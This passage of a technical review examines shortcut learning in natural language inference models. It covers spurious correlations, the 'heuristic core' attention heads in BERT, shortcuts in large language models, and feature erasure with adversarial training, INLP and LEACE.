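Debiasing contrastive learning shows that a model can improve on HANS while overlap becomes harder to detect in its representations. Lyu and colleagues plotted the representations of 200 HANS pairs, all with full overlap and half of them entailments. The entailed and non-entailed pairs were mixed together in the baseline and easier to tell apart in the contrastive model. Recognition therefore seems to be a side effect of particular losses and not a requirement for robustness. A probe could still detect overlap in the contrastive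 model, so the result is compatible with the necessity account, but that account does not specify how readable a necessary feature has to be.

### Which correlations are spurious?

Whether a readable shortcut is a fault depends partly on which correlations count as spurious. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest view in *Competency Problems*, arguing that no single word should give any information about the label in a language understanding task. "Amazing" occurs mostly in positive film reviews, but a competent reader judges the whole sentence, knowing that the word can also be used sarcastically or negated. On this view, the correlation between "amazing" and positive reviews is just as spurious as the one between "cat" and contradiction in SNLI.

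They model human bias as a tendency to discard certain examples. Suppose positive and negative labels are equally likely in an unbiased sample, and a writer rejects a negative example containing "amazing" with probability r. The share of positive examples among those with the word is then 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the share is two thirds. Collecting more data doesn't change this share, but makes its deviation from one half easier to detect.

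To find such deviations in SNLI, Gardner and colleagues compared how often each word goes with each label against the expected third:

z = (p − 1/3) / √( (1/3)(2/3) / n )

Here p is the fraction of the word's n occurrences that have the label. The threshold is strict, at a z of about 5, to account for testing 28,000 words. A word that appears with one label 38% of the time passes the threshold after roughly 2,500 occurrences. Many words passed, including common ones such as "to" and "for", which appear with the neutral label more often than chance.

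These weak correlations also seem to affect models. The researchers tested ALBERT, a small pretrained model fine-tuned on SNLI, on single-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly tied to it with the 50 least tied. The model's average probability for the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the strongly tied words. They caution that one-word inputs are unnatural and that the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

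Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that a correlation with the label does not imply an effect on the label, or vice versa. His toy example uses short reviews made of a food, a verb phrase and an adjective, such as "the pizza was delicious". If reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" predicts positive sentiment, yet swapping the foods would not change the sentiment of any review. If "was" and "wasn't" are equally common in positive and negative reviews, and so are "delicious" and "disappointing", then none of these words predicts the sentiment alone, but changing any one of them reverses it.

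The XOR task is a case of the second kind. When the 2 is independent of the label, it meets Gardner and colleagues' condition perfectly, but the network still has to use it. Their condition restricts what a word should reveal about the label by itself. It allows a model to encode the word, and they say explicitly that meaning lies in how features interact. A debiased model can therefore encode "not" without violating the condition.

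Eisenstein also doubts that the condition can be met. Even in his toy example, every word is uninformative only if the proportions are exactly balanced, and a larger grammar adds more proportions to balance. He recommends focusing on features that correlate with the label but would not change it if altered. Identifying them requires knowledge of the task, which word counts cannot provide. By that standard, "!!" is an artefact. "Not" is harder to classify, because its correlation with contradiction comes partly from its meaning and partly from the crowdworkers' habits.

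In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) raise a different objection. They accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations, but doubt that any amount of it can remove them all and still leave enough signal to learn the task. They consider four training examples: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, but a model can still memorise that "very good" is positive and get "not very good" wrong. Balancing the word pairs as well would leave nothing to learn from these examples.

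Eisenstein points out that neither his own criterion nor Gardner and colleagues' distinguishes negation from adjectives. In his example, both can be informative or uninformative, and changing either one reverses the sentiment. Yet researchers treat a model's reliance on "not" as a problem and would expect it to rely on "delicious". He suggests that looking across many tasks might provide a principle for separating them, one that favors features that directly inform only a few labels.

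## Does robust behaviour depend on the parts that compute shortcuts?

In at least one BERT model, robust behaviour depends on parts that compute shortcuts. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, switched off three small components of a model fine-tuned on MultiNLI. These belong to a group that seems to detect simple patterns, such as words that occur in both sentences. Without them, the model's accuracy on HANS pairs that swap subject and object fell from 86.7% to 3.6%. If the components had served only the overlap shortcut, removing them should have made the model more robust.

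Switching off a component shows whether the model's predictions depend on it, which probing does not. The experiment is therefore a more direct test of the argument that a robust model needs some of its shortcut features. Its main limitation is that the model was fine-tuned in the ordinary way, without debiasing.

### Attention heads and pruning

BERT splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each one. The smaller BERT updates these vectors in 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

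For token i, an attention head computes a weight aᵢⱼ for every token j in the input. The weights are positive and add up to one. The head's output is

hᵢ = O × (sum of aᵢⱼVxⱼ over all tokens j)

Here xⱼ is the vector of token j, and V and O are matrices learned in training. The layer adds hᵢ to the vector of token i. In an example pair, the premise is "The doctor advised the president" and the hypothesis is "The president advised the doctor". A head that gives the first "doctor" a large weight when it updates the second can copy information from the first to the second, such as the fact that the doctor did the advising in the premise.

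Pruning removes components from a trained network. Bhaskar and colleagues gave each head and each feed-forward network a mask m, so that its output becomes

m × h + (1 − m) × h̄

where h̄ is the component's average output over the training data. With m = 1 the component works normally. With m = 0 it produces the same average output for every input, so it no longer carries information about the particular sentence pair. This is called mean ablation. It disturbs the later layers less than setting the output to zero, because they still receive a typical value.

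The model's own parameters stayed frozen. The search was for masks that removed a chosen share of the components while keeping the predictions as close as possible to the full model's. The remaining components form a subnetwork.

### Nine heads in every subnetwork

Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MultiNLI for five passes and pruned it with 12 random seeds. When they removed half of the components, all 12 subnetworks scored within about three points of the full model on MultiNLI, but their scores on HANS varied widely. One labelled 41.4% of the subject-object swaps correctly and 18.0% of the pairs like "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Another scored 19.5% on the swaps and 50.2% on the "if" pairs, compared with 33.0% for the full model on the "if" pairs.

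Subnetworks with 70% of the components removed still scored 74% to 76% on MultiNLI, but they followed the shortcut on almost every type of HANS pair. Much of the model's accuracy on MultiNLI therefore comes from a part of the network that does not generalise to HANS.

These results could mean that the model contains separate subnetworks, some that use shortcuts and some that do not, and that training determines which of them control its output. Researchers have used this idea to explain "grokking", in which a small network memorises its training data and only much later does well on new examples. If the idea is correct, the subnetworks should have few parts in common, and the part of the network that affects the output should shrink when the model switches to the general solution.

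Neither prediction held. Nine attention heads appeared in all 24 subnetworks, including those that failed HANS. Twelve random selections of 30% of the heads would almost never all share a head. The same nine heads also appeared when the researchers pruned a version of the model saved just before its HANS scores began to rise.

To test the second prediction, they measured effective size, the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy on a given dataset is within three points of the full model's. During fine-tuning, effective size stayed roughly constant for MultiNLI, but for HANS it rose steeply as accuracy improved. The model seems to have become more robust by adding heads to an existing set rather than switching to a different one. Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine shared heads the heuristic core.

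Four of the nine heads attend to words that occur in both sentences, which a model needs to do to detect overlap. Others attend to the previous or next token. Those in the higher layers are harder to describe, but often attend to the special token that separates the sentences. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that attention patterns can be misleading about what a head contributes, so they also removed the heads and measured the effect.

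### Removing the shared heads

The table shows accuracy after mean ablation of individual heads from the full model. The last four columns contain only non-entailed HANS pairs. In the "preposition" type, a phrase such as "by the manager" separates the subject from its verb. In the "verb" type, the hypothesis is something someone in the premise only believed or said.

| Head removed | MultiNLI | Swap | Preposition | "If" | Verb |
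|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 73.5% | 33.0% | 33.4% |
| Outside the core (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% | 73.1% | 33.5% | 34.1% |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4% | 70.3% | 58.6% | 28.5% | 23.6% |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5% | 68.6% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 23.0% |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 41.8% | 21.2% | 12.7% |
| Layer 8, head 11 | 81.0% | 88.3% | 76.5% | 37.6% | 34.1% |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 72.2% | 41.1% | 38.7% |
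| First three core heads above, together | 80.4% | 3.6% | 11.1% | 20.1% | 4.7% |

Removing one head from layer 4 roughly halves accuracy on the swaps, while removing a head outside the core makes almost no difference on average. Without the three early heads, the model labels nearly every swap as an entailment, as the overlap rule would.

A likely explanation is that a model has to match words before it can compare their roles. To reject "The president advised the doctor", it must connect each noun in the hypothesis with the same noun in the premise, then detect that they have changed places. The overlap shortcut needs only the first step, while the correct answer needs both. Bhaskar and colleagues similarly conclude that heads outside the core use the core's output to compute more complex features. They infer this from the ablations and did not trace the connections between individual heads.

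The results also cast some doubt on the name "heuristic core". Removing the three early heads made entailment predictions more common on the swaps. If these heads were the only source of the overlap shortcut, such predictions should have become less common, so other parts of the model must still push overlapping pairs towards entailment. The ablations are good evidence that the model needs these heads to override the shortcut, but weaker evidence that the shortcut depends on them.

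Removing the later heads has a different effect. Removing head 10 in layer 10 raises accuracy on the "if" pairs by about eight points and lowers accuracy on MultiNLI by about two. This head may contribute to a shortcut that the model does not need, but the gain from removing it is small compared with the damage from removing the early heads.

The small drop on MultiNLI does not show that the early heads matter only for robust behaviour, because MultiNLI contains few pairs whose label depends on who did what to whom. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* reports that models fine-tuned on MultiNLI were right on 93.6% of MultiNLI's non-entailed pairs with high overlap, compared with 56.2% on HANS. A model can apparently solve most of these MultiNLI pairs without the knowledge of syntax that HANS requires.

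### Other models and other training runs

The nine heads come from a single fine-tuned model, and fine-tuning runs can differ a lot. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compared copies of BERT that performed similarly on MultiNLI. On non-entailed HANS pairs with overlapping but rearranged words, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. Bhaskar and colleagues' model already scored well above that range on the swaps, so it may not be typical.

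They found a similar pattern in RoBERTa, where 11 heads appeared in all the subnetworks and effective size again grew with accuracy on HANS. Removing single heads did less damage. The largest effect came from removing a head in layer 6, which lowered accuracy on the swaps from 99.4% to 89.8% and on the preposition pairs from 93.2% to 73.9%.

The evidence from GPT-2, an older language model that generates text from left to right, is mixed. The model scored above 30% on only one type of non-entailed HANS pair, so there was little robust behaviour to explain. Removing some of its 12 shared heads lowered accuracy on that type, while removing others raised it by up to ten points. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 learned shortcuts for contradiction as well as for entailment. They warn that models with seven billion parameters or more may generalise differently.

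The same heads may matter in other tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrased questions, eight heads appeared in every subnetwork, and five of these were also in the MultiNLI core. Accuracy on misleading question pairs fell from 14.8% to 3.3% without head 0 in layer 4. Pretraining may therefore have produced heads that match repeated words before BERT saw any NLI data, though Bhaskar and colleagues did not test this. Overlap was hard to read with probes from the pretrained BERT's last layer, but these heads are in layers 2 to 4.

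One result fits less well with the idea that robust models build on shortcut features. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) ranked a set of MultiNLI models by accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs, took the five best and the five worst, and blended the weights of two models at a time in varying proportions. Blends of two models that followed the shortcut worked well, but blends of a model that followed it with one that didn't tended to work badly. If a robust model were just a shortcut model with a few extra heads, these mixed blends should perhaps have worked better. But this is only weak evidence against a shared core, because separately trained models can use the same early heads and still differ too much elsewhere to be blended.

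None of these models had been debiased. If debiasing improves HANS scores in the same way as longer fine-tuning, by adding heads that use word matches, it should preserve the heads that find the matches. That would help explain why probes can still detect overlap after debiasing. Researchers could test this by removing the same early heads from a debiased BERT and a baseline to see whether it harms both.

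### Can masking weights remove a shortcut?

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot make a model more robust by ablating its heuristic components, but Meissner and colleagues seem to have done something close to that. They froze the weights of a BERT already fine-tuned on MultiNLI and searched for individual weights to delete. Training adjusted a score for each weight to reduce a debiasing loss, and the method zeroed any weight whose score fell below a threshold.

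They tested focal loss with two weak bias-only models, and a product of experts with a hypothesis-only model. As a control, they ran the same search with the ordinary loss. The last column of the table below covers entailed pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation word.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT, no mask | 84.4% | 62.0% | 78.5% |
| Mask, ordinary loss | 83.2% | 64.2% | 77.9% |
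| Mask, focal loss, BERT trained on 2,000 examples | 81.9% | 68.7% | 75.6% |
| Mask, focal loss, two-layer BERT | 82.2% | 67.9% | 74.0% |
| Mask, product of experts, hypothesis-only model | 82.9% | 64.3% | 79.0% |

The best mask raised overall HANS accuracy by 6.7 points, about as much as retraining the model with the same loss. The control accounts for about a third of that gain. As with retraining, the two masks that helped most on HANS made the negation errors more common, while the hypothesis-only mask slightly reduced them.

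Meissner and colleagues assume that biased behaviour is located in particular weights, which a mask can remove. Their results don't establish this, because choosing which weights to delete is a powerful form of training. They cite earlier work in which masking a pretrained model's weights worked about as well on new tasks as ordinary fine-tuning. A mask may therefore reduce bias by giving the model a new ability rather than by deleting the weights that caused the biased behaviour. For this reason, Bhaskar and colleagues removed only whole components, not individual weights.

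The two studies therefore do not conflict. Removing an early head makes its word matches unavailable to the rest of the network. Deleting selected weights can leave the matches intact but change how later layers use them, for example by weakening the path from overlap to entailment. The searches also had different goals, one to reproduce the full model's predictions and the other to change them.

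The findings are in some tension about which layers contribute to shortcuts and which to robust behaviour. Meissner and colleagues' mask removed a larger share of weights from the early layers and the attention modules, which they take as a possible sign that attention heads encode bias. But the heads that Bhaskar and colleagues' model needed most for HANS are also in early layers. Meissner and colleagues also suggest that the early layers may simply contain more weights that a model can lose without harm to its MultiNLI performance. Comparing pruning rates with those of the control mask could distinguish their two explanations, but they show rates only for a debiasing mask.

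### Shortcuts in large language models

Large language models can do NLI from a prompt, without fine-tuning on an NLI dataset, so they should have no chance to learn crowdworkers' habits from the labels. But they can learn other shortcuts from pretraining.

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, studied two of these in Meta's LLaMA-65B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-540B. They used Levy/Holt, a dataset of pairs of short sentences that mention the same two things but differ in the phrase connecting them. The prompt included four worked examples.

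The first shortcut is to answer "entailment" if the hypothesis states a known fact. The researchers asked each model whether the hypothesis alone was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the phrase in the premise with a random one, so that the premise almost never implied the hypothesis. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not entail that he is a politician from Texas, even though people may know that he is one. GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the pairs whose hypothesis it had labelled true and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 2.0 for PaLM and 1.9 for LLaMA. In a manual check, 9.6% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis, probably too few to explain such large differences.

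This is a hypothesis-only shortcut, but it comes from the model's memory of the world rather than the wording of the dataset. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true hardly helped, with error rates of 39.0% and 17.6%. When McKenna and colleagues replaced the people, places and things in both sentences with other well-known ones of the same type, the correct labels stayed the same, but the share of entailments that GPT-3.5 recognised fell from 92.3% to 55.3%. With rarely mentioned names, it fell only to 66.5%.

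The second shortcut is to answer "entailment" if the hypothesis uses a more common expression than the premise. Frequency itself has no effect on the label, but the shortcut often works because general words tend to be more common than specific ones, and a specific statement entails a general one. For example, "she sprints" entails "she runs".

To measure how much each shortcut harms performance, McKenna and colleagues separated the pairs it labels correctly from those it labels incorrectly. Their score summarises performance over all confidence thresholds, with 0 meaning random guessing and 100 meaning perfect performance.

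| Model | Known-fact shortcut: right / wrong | Frequency shortcut: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 / 8.1 | 42.1 / 32.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 / 10.8 | 53.5 / 43.2 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 / 31.5 | 63.3 / 53.0 |

When the known-fact shortcut gave the wrong answer, LLaMA and GPT-3.5 did only slightly better than chance. GPT-4 also did substantially worse on such pairs in a smaller test without worked examples. LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, so the shortcuts cannot come from later training on instructions or human feedback.

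Fine-tuning on NLI data can strengthen the frequency shortcut. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, fine-tuned four newer models on a dataset in which the verbs of entailed hypotheses are almost six times as common as those of their premises. In MultiNLI the difference is only about 5%. They then tested the models on Levy/Holt but did not rescale the scores, so these are not comparable with the scores in the table above.

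| Model | Before fine-tuning: shortcut right / wrong | After fine-tuning: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 / 61.7 | 85.2 / 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.5 / 65.0 | 80.8 / 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 / 57.2 | 83.6 / 58.8 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 / 70.6 | 85.3 / 69.7 |

The three smaller models improved by 7 to 18 points where the shortcut works and hardly changed where it fails. The largest model changed little on either group. Much of the apparent improvement in inference after fine-tuning is therefore confined to pairs that word frequency already predicts. This resembles what ordinary fine-tuning did to BERT, but Cheng and colleagues measured only behaviour, so it isn't clear whether frequency also became easier to read from the representations.

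It is harder to say whether current models still follow the overlap rule. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) introduced a test suite for large language models with 3,000 HANS pairs for each of the three overlap rules, plus sets for negation and writing style. Searches found no HANS scores for the leading models of 2026, which are far more capable than any model in the two tables, so the tables do not show how strong either shortcut is today.

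### Evidence from inside large language models

Studies of the components inside large language models have mostly examined shortcuts and inference separately. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names as a shortcut for predicting whether a film review is positive. They found attention heads that focus on the names and push the model towards a label before it has processed the whole review. Selectively deactivating these heads reduced the effect of the shortcut.

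In Bhaskar and colleagues' BERT, by contrast, removing heads that seem to detect simple patterns made the shortcut's errors much more common. The necessity argument may explain the difference. A model can judge a review without using an actor's name, but it has to match words between two sentences to compare their meaning. Two studies of different tasks and models are too few to establish this as a rule.

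*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) examines legitimate inference rather than dataset shortcuts. It looks for attention heads that read facts and heads that match those facts with the conditions of a rule. This matching resembles matching a hypothesis with its premise. The study runs a model on a correct and a corrupted version of a problem, then copies activations from the correct run into the corrupted one. If copying one head's activation restores the answer, that head probably carries the missing information.

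*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to study negation in multilingual models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates a model's activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers try to work out what each direction, or feature, represents, and can add or remove it to see how the model's output changes.

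Searches of the literature up to October 2026 found no circuit or sparse-autoencoder study that compares an NLI model before and after debiasing. One reason may be that debiasing research has largely stayed with older models, while interpretability researchers have moved to larger ones. For example, *DBR* (2025), which masks shortcut words during training and encourages the model to keep its predictions the same, is explicitly for BERT-type models. The general approach is available, since the survey by Barez and colleagues has a section on "model diffing", or comparing the internals of two related models.

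Such a comparison would have to account for the weaknesses of interpretability tools. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) use NLI as an example of a task where researchers discovered shortcuts by trial and error. They suggest that interpretability methods could one day find such shortcuts automatically, measure their use and repair them, but argue that current features are often too unstable for this. Changing one feature can affect several behaviours, and the features that a sparse autoencoder finds depend on its training data. For example, they cite a feature linked to refusing requests that was found in chat-formatted text but did not generalise to web text.

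An NLI study would also share a problem with probing, because a feature that seems to represent overlap in MultiNLI might instead represent the predicted label. HANS could help to separate the two. Every HANS pair has full overlap, so an overlap feature should be active on all of them, while a feature that represents predicted entailment should be inactive on pairs that the model correctly rejects.

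## What happens when the shortcut feature is erased from the representation?

Erasing a shortcut can make an NLI model more robust, but it can also make the model worse at the task. Training an encoder to hide hypothesis cues has slightly improved results on other datasets without lowering accuracy on SNLI. Erasing overlap or negation from a trained model has mostly lowered accuracy, apparently because the erased directions also contain information needed for the task.

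### Training the encoder against an adversary

The standard debiasing losses constrain only the model's predictions. Adversarial training also constrains the representation, by penalising the encoder when a second classifier can detect the shortcut in that representation. *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to hypothesis cues in SNLI.

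Their model was InferSent, a recurrent network older than BERT that encodes the premise and the hypothesis separately. The hypothesis vector h contains nothing about the premise, so a classifier that predicts the label from h alone must be using hypothesis cues. BERT reads both sentences together and has no such vector. The second classifier, called the adversary, learns to predict the NLI label from h. Each training step has three parts:

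1. The main classifier predicts the label from both vectors, and the training procedure adjusts this classifier and the encoder to lower its loss.
2. The adversary predicts the label from h, and the procedure adjusts the adversary's weights to lower the adversary's loss.
3. When the adversary's gradient reaches the encoder, the procedure multiplies it by a negative number. The encoder's parameters then move in the direction that raises the adversary's loss.

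The third part is gradient reversal. Suppose h = u + c·v, where c is 1 if the hypothesis contains "nobody" and v is the direction in which the encoder records this. If the adversary has weights a, gradient reversal shrinks a·v. The encoder can do this by shrinking v, which removes the cue, or by turning v towards a direction orthogonal to a, which only hides the cue from the current adversary. The adversary's failure is therefore weak evidence that the cue is gone. A better test is to freeze the encoder and train a new classifier to predict c from h.

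Belinkov and colleagues ran this test and found that the encoder still contained the cue. The adversary performed poorly during training, as intended, but a new classifier trained on the frozen encoder came close to the accuracy of an ordinary hypothesis-only model. The main model's accuracy on SNLI fell only slightly, from 84.2% to 83.6%.

One reason may be that adversarial training could not change the pretrained word vectors, which stayed fixed. The vectors alone contain much of the cue. A classifier on top of an encoder with random weights predicted 63.3% of labels correctly from the hypothesis, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label.

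A second method reduced what a fresh classifier could recover, but it also made the model considerably less accurate. For some training pairs, the researchers replaced the premise with a random one and used gradient reversal to penalise the hypothesis encoder if the model still predicted the original label. At strong settings, the fresh classifier did worse than it did with the random encoder. Even the version with the best validation accuracy scored only 78.3% on SNLI, and its accuracy on the hard subset fell from 68.0% to 55.6%.

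A model that had only stopped using hypothesis cues should have done better on the hard subset. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that this subset may have cues of its own, or that the encoder lost information about the hypothesis in general. They favour the first explanation because one version of the model became much less likely to predict contradiction for hypotheses with words such as "sleeping" and "nobody".

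### Using many adversaries at once

If an encoder can hide a cue from one adversary, several adversaries with different starting weights should leave it fewer places to hide. Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, tested this with the same type of model. With n adversaries, the encoder's loss is

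L = (1 − λ) L_NLI − (λ/n) × (sum of the adversaries' losses)

where λ sets the strength of the adversarial term. After training, they froze the encoder, trained 20 new linear classifiers on the hypothesis vectors and recorded the best one's accuracy:

| Adversaries during training | Vector of 2,048 numbers | 1,024 numbers | 512 numbers | 256 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 66% | 65% | 65% |
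| One | 62% | 58% | 52% | 44% |
| Five | 58% | 53% | 45% | 42% |
| Twenty | 53% | 52% | 44% | 44% |

With a vector of 2,048 numbers, InferSent's usual size, one adversary removed little of the cue and 20 removed considerably more. The cue was harder to remove from larger vectors, which fits the idea that it can move to directions an adversary doesn't use. In every setting, the new classifiers stayed above the 34% accuracy expected from always guessing the most common label.

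Using more adversaries also better preserved the main model's accuracy. With a single adversary, Stacey and colleagues could reduce the bias further by setting λ to 0.9 or more, but accuracy then dropped sharply. With 20 adversaries, accuracy did not start to fall even at the highest values of λ.

They then tested models trained on SNLI on 12 other datasets, including SNLI's hard subset. The table shows changes from a baseline without adversaries, in percentage points.

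| Method | SNLI | SNLI hard | Average, 13 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | −3.9 | +4.2 | +1.2 |
| One adversary | +0.2 | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| 20 adversaries | +0.8 | +1.7 | +2.5 |

Among the NLI experiments on removing information, these results are the best evidence that removing bias from the representation helps. The method that removed the most bias had the highest average, and it improved accuracy on SNLI, while a product of experts lowered it by almost four points. In a separate comparison over ten random seeds, the gain on the hard subset was statistically significant with 20 adversaries (p = 0.015) but not with one (p = 0.07).

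The case is weaker than it looks from the averages. Most of the advantage comes from FN+ and SPR, two datasets converted from paraphrase and semantic-role data. The baseline scored only 38.4% and 30.4% on them, and the ensemble gained 12 to 14 points. On the other 11 datasets, each of the three methods gained only about half a point on average. On the hard subset, which tests most directly for reliance on hypothesis cues, the product of experts gained more than twice as much as the ensemble, even though it has no term that removes the cues from the representation.

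The removal was also limited to information that a linear classifier can use. With 512-dimensional vectors and five linear adversaries, a new linear classifier recovered only 44%, but one with hidden layers recovered 66%. Adversaries with hidden layers reduced the 66% to 60%, but a linear classifier could then recover 55%.

Stacey and colleagues argue that this limit doesn't matter if the model's classifier is linear, since a classifier that cannot learn the bias from a representation cannot be influenced by it. This is right in principle, but 53% is far above 34%, so a linear classifier could learn some of the bias from their largest vectors. Their main classifier also receives the element-by-element product of the two sentence vectors, and the test on the hypothesis vector does not cover that product.

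### Projecting a feature out of a trained model

Researchers can also erase a feature after training, without changing the encoder. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a linear probe to predict the feature and removes the direction the probe uses. Amnesic probing later used the same method.

A representation with two numbers, z = (t, s), shows how erasing the shortcut feature affects the task. Here t is 1 for contradictions and −1 for other pairs, and s is 1 if the hypothesis contains a negation and −1 if it does not. The final classifier predicts contradiction if t is positive, so it does not use s.

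Suppose a representation has two features, s for whether a sentence pair contains a negation and t for whether it is a contradiction. Half of the pairs contain a negation, and 80% of those are contradictions, compared with 20% of the pairs without one. The first probe uses s, which predicts negation perfectly, and the first projection sets s to zero. The classifier still works because t remains. But t also predicts negation with 80% accuracy, so the second probe uses t and the second projection removes it, after which the classifier does no better than chance.

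*LEACE* (2023) introduced the more precise method of the same name, which needs only one step and no probe. It relies on the fact that a linear probe cannot beat a constant guess if every number in the representation has zero covariance with the feature. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. Among the linear transformations that achieve this, LEACE uses the one that changes the representation least on average:

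z′ = z − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (z − μ)

Here μ is the average representation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the representation vary together. From right to left, the formula first centres the representation and rescales it so that all directions vary equally and independently. P then picks out the part that covaries with the feature, and Σ^(1/2) returns this part to the original scale before LEACE subtracts it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that P covers at most one direction for a yes-or-no feature.

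In the example, LEACE replaces t with t − 0.6s and sets s to zero:

| Pair | Original (t, s) | INLP, first step | INLP, second step | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction with negation | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.4, 0) |
| Contradiction without negation | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1.6, 0) |
| Other pair with negation | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1.6, 0) |
| Other pair without negation | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.4, 0) |

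After LEACE, the first number averages zero both with and without negation, so a linear probe trained in the ordinary way learns nothing about negation from it. A nonlinear probe could still identify negation perfectly, because the values 0.4 and −1.6 occur only with negation and 1.6 and −0.4 only without it. The final classifier still gets all four cases right, but its score now depends on negation, and before LEACE it did not. Contradictions with a negation are now close to the boundary, where a little noise would cause errors.

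This side effect comes from the correlation in the data. If contradictions were equally common with and without negation, LEACE would set s to zero and leave t unchanged, and INLP would have nothing to remove after its first probe. A fair test of erasure therefore needs data in which the feature does not predict the label.

### Erasing overlap and "!!" from RoBERTa

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on subsets of MultiNLI in which the shortcut feature and the label were independent. They then applied INLP to the 1,024-dimensional representation of the first token. As the projections went on, they trained new linear classifiers on what was left, one to detect the feature and one to do the NLI task.

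The researchers compared the effects of erasing word overlap, which they consider necessary for the task, and erasing the irrelevant "!!" they had added to some hypotheses. After about 300 projections, the probe's accuracy for overlap dropped markedly, as did task accuracy on high-overlap, non-entailed pairs, which debiasing is supposed to help with. Average accuracy over all the validation pairs fell less. Removing the "!!" had no significant effect on the task.

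For negation, task accuracy stayed higher for longer and then dropped suddenly. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a necessary feature is part of larger combinations, such as a negation and the word it negates, so removing the feature also removes the combination.

This agrees with Bhaskar and colleagues' finding that a BERT model failed on subject-object swaps without three attention heads that seem to match words. But INLP is imprecise. Its three hundred projections remove up to 29% of all directions, and Joshi and colleagues do not report a control that removed the same number of random directions. In amnesic probing, removing many random directions from BERT sometimes did as much harm as removing the property. The result for "!!" is only a partial control, because such an easily read feature probably takes fewer projections to erase.

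*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one well-chosen projection hid gender in word vectors from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the remaining information less. Repeating the overlap experiment with that method or with LEACE would show more clearly how much of the damage comes from losing overlap information and how much from removing directions from the representation.

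### Why erasure can damage the task

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that the problem is the probe, the classifier that INLP and adversarial training use to find the feature. Both methods assume that the probe uses only that feature. Kumar and colleagues prove that this assumption can fail even if the feature is stored separately from the task information and predicts its own label perfectly.

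Their proof concerns max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if it trains long enough on data that a straight boundary can separate. If the task feature t agrees with s on the examples nearest the boundary, tilting the probe slightly towards t moves these examples further from the boundary. The probe therefore uses t as well, although s alone would give 100% accuracy.

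In the two-number example, a clean probe has weights (0, 1). If the probe tilts to (0.6, 0.8), the projection replaces t with 0.64t − 0.48s. A contradiction with t = 1 and a particularly clear negation, s = 2, then gets 0.64 − 0.96 = −0.32. The final classifier, which ignored negation before the erasure, now labels this example wrongly. Further projections cannot undo this, because each one only removes more information.

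To test this on real data, Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on a version of MultiNLI with two labels, contradiction and non-contradiction. The feature to erase was the presence of a negation word such as "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". They first trained a "clean" classifier on pairs that either all contained a negation word or all lacked one, so it could not learn to use negation as a cue. Erasing negation should therefore not change its predictions.

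The experiments varied the correlation between negation and contradiction in the data that INLP used, from none to strong. INLP eventually reduced the clean classifier to random guessing whenever there was a correlation, but not when there was none. The classifier stayed frozen, so part of the drop may reflect a mismatch between its old weights and the altered representation rather than lost information.

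Stopping early is not safe either. In a similar experiment on synthetic text, stopping INLP when task accuracy began to drop, which is the usual advice, left the classifier more dependent on the unwanted feature than it had been before the erasure.

For adversarial training, they measured reliance on negation with a spuriousness score:

ψ = |1 − (model's accuracy on the minority group) / (clean model's accuracy on the minority group)|

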